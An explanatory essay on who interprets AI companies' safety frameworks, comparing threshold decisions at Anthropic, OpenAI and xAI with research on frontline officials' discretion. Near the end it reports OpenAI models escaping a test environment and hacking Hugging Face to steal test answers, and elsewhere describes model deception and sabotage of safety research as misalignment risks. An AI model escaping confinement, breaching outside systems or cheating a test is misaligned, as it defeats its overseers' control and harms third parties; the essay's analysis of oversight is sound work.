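# Who decides what an AI company's safety framework means

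## What safety frameworks are and why they need interpreting

A safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers "catastrophic" risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves lesser harms to other policies. Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The company wrote it, and the company's board can amend it.

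### From threshold to decision

The classic design is an if-then rule. In advance, the company describes a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and names the safeguards a model at that level would need, such as filters against misuse or tighter protection of the model's weights (the files of numbers that make the model work). Staff test each new model. Someone weighs the results and makes a formal finding, called a determination, on whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company puts the safeguards in place and someone has to find that they are adequate. The company can then decide whether to go on training the model, use it internally or release it.

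Anthropic went through this sequence in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant mainly to stop people with modest skills from getting chemical or biological weapons. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said the framework had led it to build better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers.

The final decision need not be a yes or no. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. A decision can also come before there is a model to test. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training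 for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called this a precaution and said that no security incident had prompted it. Version 3.4 lets the company take such steps in cases that the policy does not list. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that disclosed the delay, that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

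Outsiders learn of these choices mostly from two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and reports its tests and safety findings. A Risk Report, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026, appears every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. It covers all the models the company has released, plus internal models that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. Anthropic must also estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It may redact parts of the public version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, noted that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

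### How frameworks spread

The idea dates from 2023, when Holden Karnofsky, who later led the writing of version 3 of Anthropic's policy, worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls, in a personal capacity, that the hope was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind also published its own framework. In the Seoul commitments, many companies then promised to write similar policies. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* lists these commitments among the developments that Anthropic's policy probably helped bring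 about. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with a framework, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. By then, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require large developers to publish one.

### One threshold, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's wording has therefore spread widely, but it leaves a lot open to interpretation. One threshold in version 3.4 concerns "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning those that somebody already knows how to make. Roughly, a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Someone has to decide what nearly every phrase in the full sentence means.

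| Words in the threshold | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|
| "ability" | How hard testers must try to draw a skill out of the model before they conclude that it is absent |
| "significantly help" | How much help counts, and compared with what: a textbook, a search engine, last year's models |
| "individuals or groups" | How large and how well funded a group may be |
| "basic technical backgrounds" | Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which takes in both the microbiologist and the software engineer |
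| "create/obtain and deploy" | Whether help with one hard step is enough, or the model must help along the whole path |
| "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How likely the damage must be, and how many casualties make a catastrophe |

Anthropic is more specific about such words in its neighbouring threshold, on novel weapons. In footnotes, it gives COVID-19 as the yardstick for harm, describes a well-resourced team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and suggests comparing the model's help with the help available in a world that had only the best AI of 2023. Most of these footnotes are examples rather than definitions. The threshold for non-novel weapons has only one example, an undergraduate degree.

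Tighter wording would help, but probably less than one might expect, because the evidence is as unclear as the text. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is quite different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to get more realistic evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

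By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The threshold's wording did not settle what to do when the tests were inconclusive, so people at Anthropic had to decide, and they chose caution. A company that required proof of danger before acting could have left the safeguards off after seeing the same results.

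The September 2026 system card gives an example of a determination. Anthropic writes "we judge" that the model has CB-1 capabilities, its label for this threshold, but falls short of the next threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons. It makes this judgment "with some uncertainty". The summary also describes CB-1 as being able to "meaningfully help" someone "synthesize a known weapon". The policy says "significantly" instead of "meaningfully", and it includes "deploy" as well as "create". Perhaps the summary's wording was only meant to be shorter, but a model that could help with synthesis and nothing afterwards would fit that description and might not meet the policy's threshold.

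The same problem arises outside biology. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### From lists of controls to strong arguments

Anthropic's early policies tried to limit this sort of judgment when it came to safeguards. Each AI Safety Level came with a list of required controls, which the company had to have in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

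Anthropic began moving away from fixed lists of requirements in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead asked staff for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also replaced much of the detail in the ASL-3 controls with general standards. Version 3.0 of the framework, in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future levels of capability "overly rigid", and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue. At the threshold for non-novel weapons, a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, either by using the company's products or by stealing the model. Anthropic says this will "likely" require restrictions that users cannot easily trick their way around, and some protection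 against opportunistic theft.

That sentence comes from a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. At this threshold, Anthropic does promise to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, so the framework still lists some safeguards that the company has already built. Anthropic also expects to meet the industry standard for this threshold but doesn't guarantee it. It is firmly obliged to produce a strong argument only in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

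With a list, anyone who has access can check whether the company runs the classifier, but the strength of an argument depends on who is judging it. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section of eight numbered claims on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, and Anthropic rates the possibility "unlikely" in two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. A reader could accept all four and still question whether together they justify "very unlikely".

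Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, make that decision.

Version 3 increased the amount of interpretation needed, but the old lists already needed plenty. Karnofsky recalls that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard was for. Some thought it had to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the model. Others thought the bar was lower, and Karnofsky believes the company probably met that lower bar without one of the main controls it had worked on.

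### The company's reasons and the critics' objection

Anthropic justifies the change partly by arguing that nobody can write the right list years ahead. It also argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The strictest measures may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

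Karnofsky gives another reason, which bears most directly on how thresholds get interpreted. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky thinks the company made no unreasonable calls, but lighter consequences should make an honest finding easier. Karnofsky wanted the change and led it, so this account deserves some caution, but few companies would volunteer such an admission.

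Critics reply that a flexible policy makes motivated reasoning easier, a worry that Karnofsky accepts as fair "as far as it goes". One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, an online forum, goes further, arguing that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another complains that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky grants that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it, but points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had long allowed for competitors who did not follow similar rules. Another commenter was astonished that so few people mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from a stock market listing, which has since taken place.

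Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more favourable, because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the models are highly capable and the redactions are significant, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, asks for it.

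The objection about changing the commitment seems correct, but it applies equally to the old policy, since Anthropic could rewrite either. Version 3 does make outside criticism harder. An outsider could once point to a missing required control and be plainly right, but now has to show that an argument is weak, often without seeing all the evidence behind it. Karnofsky expects observers to compare different companies' Risk Reports and put pressure on the companies with poor ones, which could work if other companies publish them and the redactions stay modest.

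Rules that leave this much open are common in government, where caseworkers and police officers have real discretion in applying general rules to particular people. An AI company's framework raises the same questions as a welfare office's rules: who decides what a rule means in a particular case, how they record the decision, and who can challenge it.

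## What research on frontline officials found, and how far it fits AI companies

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the classic account of this kind of discretion, the political scientist Michael Lipsky asked why schools, police forces, welfare offices and lower courts so often depart from their stated policies. He argued that the staff who meet the public, the "street-level bureaucrats", effectively make the policy themselves, mostly because their working conditions leave them little alternative.

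### How routines become policy

Nobody can write detailed enough instructions for these jobs. A police officer who walks into a bar fight cannot look up the right response, and most people want a judge to take some account of the particular defendant. Adding rules doesn't necessarily help. Most welfare departments had so many regulations, and changed them so often, that caseworkers could keep to only the most basic ones and had to choose when to apply the rest.

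Officials use this freedom under pressure. Legal aid lawyers might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients while actively working for only a dozen or so. An observer of one court found that it handled 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. Lipsky argues that more money brings limited relief, because a better service attracts more applicants until the quality drops again.

Their goals are vague too, often because legislators who could not agree passed the disagreement on to the agency. A welfare office is meant to support poor people and also reduce their dependence on support. Such goals make it hard to tell who is doing the job well. A training programme that finds work for 40 per cent of its trainees could be excellent or poor, depending on who enrolled. Agencies therefore measure what they can count, such as arrests or closed cases, and staff adjust their work to improve those numbers.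 When one employment agency began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, the counsellors focused more on the people who were easiest to place.

Officials cope by developing routines. They limit demand, lower their own aims, and come to see their clients in ways that make the shortfall easier to accept. A welfare office in New York closed its doors at noon because its staff could not process any more Medicaid applications that day. No legislature had voted for this, but it was the policy for anyone who arrived later. Lipsky's central claim is that such routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

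Frontline officials' choices are also hard to take away. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to do so in a failed attempt to integrate its housing projects racially. Under its plan, applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to look after their traditional clients, who were elderly, poor and white, told those clients how to qualify as emergencies. Other people's files went missing, and managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies.

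Lipsky warned that he was describing central tendencies and that readers would recognise exceptions. Such a theory also leaves open how much a decision depends on which official makes it.

### The same kind of case before different judges

Asylum decisions in the United States are an unusually good test of whether officials apply the same rule differently. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview applicants first, and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, who hear most of the claims that the officers do not grant. The officers and judges all applied the same legal definition of a refugee. Clerks assigned cases at random within each regional asylum office, and immigration court administrators assigned them without regard to merit. Over time, two officers in the same office should therefore see a similar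 mix of strong and weak claims, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain a large gap between the officers' grant rates.

To make the comparison fairer still, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues focused on 15 countries (11 for the asylum officers) that produce many successful claims, and left out officers with fewer than 50 such cases. They treated an officer as an outlier if the officer's grant rate differed from the office's average by more than half of that average. In an office that granted 40 per cent of claims, an officer who granted less than 20 per cent or more than 60 per cent would be an outlier.

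Some offices were very consistent. In Region D (the government withheld the offices' names), 2 per cent of officers were outliers, against 51 per cent in Region H. Part of that difference is arithmetic. Region D granted 62 per cent of claims and Region H only 26 per cent, and a band of half the average is much narrower when the average is low. But Region E also granted 26 per cent, and only 18 per cent of its officers were outliers, so arithmetic can't explain the whole difference.

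One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building to 88 per cent. Among judges in New York, grant rates for Albanians ranged from 5 to 96 per cent. A separate analysis, TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality*, also concluded that the judge's identity often mattered more than the facts of the case.

These figures do not show which judges were right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues acknowledge that a judge far from the average may be deciding more fairly than the rest, and they recommended better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who wrote a response to the study, also cautioned against drastic remedies, as Washington University in St. Louis reported in *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

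The figures also fit Lipsky's explanation only in part. Judges in one building work under the same rules and have roughly the same caseload, so lack of time cannot by itself explain why one judge grants 5 per cent of claims and another grants 88 per cent. Grant rates varied with the judge's gender and earlier career, which suggests that outlook and experience also matter.

As Chang and Brewer (2022) point out, Lipsky thought that discretion came from coping with dilemmas at work rather than from officials' own values. Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno, who collected stories from police officers, teachers and counsellors, later gave those values a larger role. The workers they studied tended to describe themselves as agents of the citizens they dealt with, rather than of the state. They judged each person and what that person deserved, then applied, stretched or ignored the rules accordingly.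 They could therefore be generous to people they thought deserving and harsh to others.

### Ways to control discretion

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, asked in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) how to cut back unnecessary discretion and control the rest. Goldsmith and Yang's *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2026) quotes a definition in which officials have discretion when they are free "to choose among possible courses of action and inaction" within the effective limits of their authority. The word "effective" matters because a strict rule that nobody enforces leaves an official about as free as no rule would.

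Davis proposed three ways to control officials' discretion. Confining it means setting its outer limits, mainly through rules. Structuring it means guiding how officials choose within those limits, for example by having them publish their policies, findings and reasons. Checking it means having someone else review the choice. Dutch administrative law, as *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) describes it, contains all three. Officials may act only on the basis of a law, they must prepare decisions carefully and justify them, a superior often has to sign the decisions, and citizens can object and then go to court without a lawyer.

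In these terms, when Anthropic replaced lists of required controls with published arguments, it confined discretion somewhat less and structured it more. Whether the change was an improvement depends largely on how well that discretion is checked.

The asylum offices show that thorough checking can still miss large differences between officers. New officers took a five-week course, each office held four hours of training a week, and a supervisor reviewed every decision before it went out. Region H had all of this, yet half its officers were outliers. This is probably because supervisors see one file at a time, and a single refusal can look reasonable. One officer in Region H decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none, a pattern that is visible only when someone compares the cases.

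### From caseworkers to system designers

Automation is another way of controlling caseworkers. Bovens and Zouridis describe the Dutch student grants office, where officials once had enormous leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

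In the mid-1960s the office began to install computers. At first they only stored information and printed decisions, but each step the office automated had to take a standard form. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a "screen-level" bureaucracy, in which officials still deal with citizens but fill in fixed templates and follow digital decision trees. In the final stage, the "system-level" bureaucracy, software decides nearly all individual cases, and the key people are the system analysts and software designers. The caseworker's prejudices about cars and sewing disappear. However, a designer's choice about how to define income now applies to every student, and legal controls had developed around caseworkers, not designers. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) have since extended the argument to organisations that rely on data science.

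British writers on social work had meanwhile been arguing that managers, partly through information technology, had almost ended social workers' professional discretion. Tony Evans and John Harris disagreed in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* (2004). They argued that both sides of the debate treated discretion as either present or absent, when it comes in degrees and varies by situation. They also thought that many writers greatly overestimated how well managers' control worked. One study they discuss found that three social work teams in a single local authority had no common approach to deciding who could get an assessment, despite central and local guidance.

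Evans and Harris add that more rules may create more discretion. In an example from Lipsky, American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if the patients were about to be admitted. Doctors apparently used this pre-admission exception to treat other outpatients when they thought it right, with no intention of admitting them. When the hospitals gained permission to treat outpatients openly, the pre-admission list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months.

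Bovens and Zouridis seem right about routine cases, and Evans and Harris about complicated ones. Goldsmith and Yang reach a similar view from the later research, which broadly agrees that technology's effect depends on the task. They expect AI to move discretion around within government rather than simply reduce it. They also cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion went into them. A complete record of outcomes can therefore make decisions look more mechanical than they were.

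AI companies have a lot of this system-level discretion. An employee who adjusts how readily a classifier blocks questions about viruses decides for every student, researcher and would-be attacker who asks one. Anthropic made a similar but broader choice when it released one model as both Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards for different users.

### How well Lipsky's conditions fit AI companies

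In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) applied Lipsky's ideas to the automated systems that technology platforms use to make decisions about people, such as which YouTube videos can earn advertising money. They argue that a human official who meets an unfamiliar case can rethink the rule before deciding, while an algorithm can at best learn from the mistake afterwards.

Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed pictures of breastfeeding, and its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted if the baby was not eating. An algorithm trained on earlier pictures would have applied the boundary it had already learned. This contrast between moderators and algorithms is weaker for today's language models, which can read a policy and reason about an unusual case before they answer.

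Alkhatib and Bernstein's work is the closest precedent for applying Lipsky's ideas to AI companies, but it predates safety frameworks by four years and concerns decisions about users rather than findings about a model. Applying Lipsky's ideas to those findings means arguing by analogy. Three groups at an AI company make judgments under a framework: staff who test models, executives who sign determinations and staff who handle users. Lipsky's conditions appear to fit some of these groups better than others. This assessment is based on the nature of their work and what companies publish, not on a study of the staff.

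| Lipsky's condition | Staff who test models | Executives who sign determinations | Staff who handle users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular contact with the people affected (part of Lipsky's definition) | No. They deal with a model | No. The people at risk are the public at large | Yes, though software screens most requests first |
| Too few resources for the task | Largely. Realistic studies can take longer than the gap between models | Weak fit. They are busy, but they can delay a model or order more work | Probably, given the number of users |
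| Demand that grows with supply | Partly. Each new model needs testing, but the company decides how many to build | No. The decisions are few and the company sets the timetable | Probably. An easier appeal would attract more appeals |
| Vague or conflicting goals | Yes. They need to know how much help is "significant" | Yes. They weigh safety against revenue and competitors | Yes. They should stop misuse without obstructing legitimate science |
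| Performance that is hard to measure | Yes. They rarely learn what a model would have done for a real attacker | Yes. A year without a catastrophe proves little | Partly. The company can recheck a sample of cases |
| Clients who have no choice and little influence | No clients. Their colleagues are waiting for the result | No clients. The public cannot opt out of the risk, but it has not applied for anything | Partly. Most users can switch to a competitor |

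All three groups have vague goals and results they cannot measure, and this is probably the most useful part of Lipsky for understanding AI companies. Just as an agency that cannot measure public safety counts arrests, a company that cannot measure a model's danger may give too much weight to tests that are quick to run. A threshold can then gradually come to mean whatever the usual tests detect. Anthropic has at least recognized the problem in biology, where it says that passing the quick tests is no longer good evidence of how dangerous a model is.

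### Where the analogy fails

Lipsky's other conditions are mostly missing when executives decide about a threshold, and he warned that without them the analysis is "less likely to be appropriate". The book's example is a legal aid office that limits its lawyers to four or five cases at a time. They would behave differently from lawyers with a much heavier load. Executives likewise have few cases, and they can ask for more evidence or postpone the decision, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run. There is little reason to expect overload to push them into crude routines. The pressure that Karnofsky described came from what a finding would have obliged the company to do, and extra staff would not have relieved it.

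The people with discretion at Anthropic are also more senior than those Lipsky studied. Street-level bureaucrats defend their freedom against managers who want to restrict it, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an argument is good enough. The people below them still have influence. Drawing on the sociologist David Mechanic, Lipsky notes that junior staff gain power from expertise and from control over information that their superiors need. An executive who reads a summary of several hundred test runs depends heavily on whoever chose the tests and wrote the summary. But this is the ordinary influence of an expert adviser, who has less freedom than a police officer alone on patrol.

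Maynard-Moody and Musheno's workers responded to a person in front of them, but a company deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold has no such client. Nobody receives a refusal letter or has an obvious reason to appeal. Representation makes a difference in asylum cases. Immigration judges granted asylum to 46 per cent of applicants who had legal representation and 16 per cent of those who did not. Lawyers choosing stronger cases may explain some of that gap, but Ramji-Nogales and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it. When a company decides that its model is below a threshold, the people who might suffer from a mistake have no representative unless the company appoints one, and they are much harder to identify than the customers and investors who want the model.

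The biggest weakness in the comparison is that AI companies decide too few similar cases. A company could be as erratic as the Miami immigration court without anyone being able to show it. The asylum study worked because hundreds of officials had each decided dozens or hundreds of comparable claims, which clerks had assigned at random. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If each report counted as one case, the company would need between 12 and 25 years to reach the 50 cases that the study required of each asylum officer. By then the models, the tests and probably the policy would have changed many times, and there would still be no one else deciding the same cases to compare Anthropic with.

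Decisions about users are different because there are many of them and some are alike. A company could randomly assign similar cases to its reviewers and compare their decisions, much as the asylum study did.

For thresholds, the closest substitute would be to give the same evidence to several qualified people who do not confer, and see how much their findings differ. This would show whether a determination depended on who made it, but not whether it was correct, since the reviewers might share a mistake. Region D's asylum officers agreed with one another remarkably well, but we can't tell from this whether 62 per cent was the right share of claims to grant.

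## Ambiguous wording: how it arises, is disputed and is rewritten

Reviewers who see the same evidence may disagree about a threshold because they read its wording differently. Safety frameworks make this possible in at least four ways.

### Where the wording is open

Words of degree are the most obvious source of ambiguity. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must not deploy a model with "High" capability, the lower of two thresholds for each type of danger, until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework does not state how much remaining risk would be acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, based on the model's capabilities, the safeguards themselves and the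 risk that other companies' models already pose. Safeguards that were insufficient could therefore become sufficient after a competitor releases a dangerous model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model, illustrates how broadly the phrase can be read. Testers found six "universal jailbreaks", techniques that consistently got harmful requests past one of the main safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, mainly because such techniques are hard to find and it expected to catch people who used them. Another reader could disagree, and the framework contains nothing that would settle the disagreement.

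Scope terms determine which models a company has to assess. OpenAI's framework covers any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing safeguards report already deals with the risk. The plausible-chance standard is partly circular, since the company needs some idea of what the tests would show before deciding whether to run them.

A duty applies in fewer cases when several conditions must be met together. For example, heavy redactions alone do not require Anthropic to get an outside review of a Risk Report. If Anthropic finds that its models fall just short of "highly capable", it needs a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Conditions cause more trouble when readers cannot tell what they apply to, as happened with OpenAI's phrase "in conjunction with".

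Finally, some terms depend on what the company itself believes. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met "if we determine" that its models have certain effects. Read literally, this wording means that a model that has those effects without anyone noticing has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic also has 30 days to publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model, but the 30 days start when it determines that the model is unusually risky, so a slow decision delays publication. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, by contrast, describe what a model can do, whatever the company believes, so an outsider could in principle prove the company wrong about whether a model has crossed them.

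Some of this openness is deliberate. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI, however, left one of its requirements ambiguous by accident, and wrote in February 2026 that it had only "recently realized" this.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), explained the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides afterwards what a standard required.

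Rules take more work to write than standards, and they fit some cases badly. A speed limit of 50 may be too low on an empty road and too high in fog. But everyone who applies a standard has to work out what it means, and people may not know whether they complied until someone decides. Kaplow argued that a rule is more likely to be worth the effort of writing when the same situation comes up often.

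On that reasoning, standards suit AI thresholds fairly well, because companies make few determinations and the models keep changing. But an AI company, unlike a driver whose speed must be reasonable, often has the final say on whether it met the standard. That is probably a bigger problem than the vagueness.

Clear rules do not end arguments either. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' commitments, describes a case at xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent.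 The numbers were beyond dispute, so the argument was about which models the limit covered, but the clear limit at least let outsiders see that xAI had something to explain.

People who have analysed OpenAI's framework closely have found few firm obligations in it. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards rarely specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) sorted the provisions by whether they demand, encourage or merely allow an action. They found that the framework calls for evaluations of only a small minority of AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous systems.

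Their title is a little too strong, since OpenAI does commit to testing every model the framework covers. But the point about the chief executive is fair. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes all the final decisions and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model had passed all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI regards as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out.

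Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group said that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. It argued that this was also illegal, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

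OpenAI had conceded in a note in the system card that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability needs these safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it meant to require them only when the capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for, say, a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

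Four passages of the framework bear on who was right.

| Passage | What it provides | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity: required safeguards | "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| High cybersecurity: description of the risk | A model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
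| Long-range autonomy | A model with this ability and High capability in any category needs a misalignment safeguards report | The Midas Project's, on balance |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | The model's lack of autonomous capability is one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that the risk is low enough | The Midas Project's |

The phrase OpenAI relied on appears in the framework, but it describes the danger rather than the company's duty. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the safeguards exist to deal with that danger, which only an autonomous model can pose. But on OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity requirement adds almost nothing, because the separate entry on autonomy already covers every autonomous model with a High rating. On the Midas Project's reading, both provisions have a purpose, because the requirement covers cybersecurity and the autonomy entry extends similar protection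 to autonomous models with High ratings in other categories.

The most important text is the appendix, which allows OpenAI to use a model's lack of autonomy as part of its argument that the risk is low enough, and suggests autonomy tests as evidence. A model without autonomy could therefore have met the requirement, but OpenAI would have had to make that argument.

That would have been difficult. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Experts may have been guiding the model, so this does not prove it was autonomous, but it is awkward for OpenAI's position. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.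 OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the new model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It assumed the cybersecurity capability was present because it could not rule it out, but it left out the safeguards because its imperfect tests had not shown autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

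Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous and complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also thought the wording was clear. Perhaps better evidence comes from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which had treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards well before the dispute over this model.

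OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the question before the release. OpenAI's reading prevailed in practice because the company had already acted on it.

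### The argument returns after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*), so OpenAI could hardly argue this time that they lacked autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were.

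*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The breach illustrates the weakness of safeguards that depend on a company's estimate of how autonomous its model is. It does not prove that the Midas Project had read the February clause correctly. Even on the group's reading, OpenAI might have argued that a model under test was not in "large-scale internal deployment".

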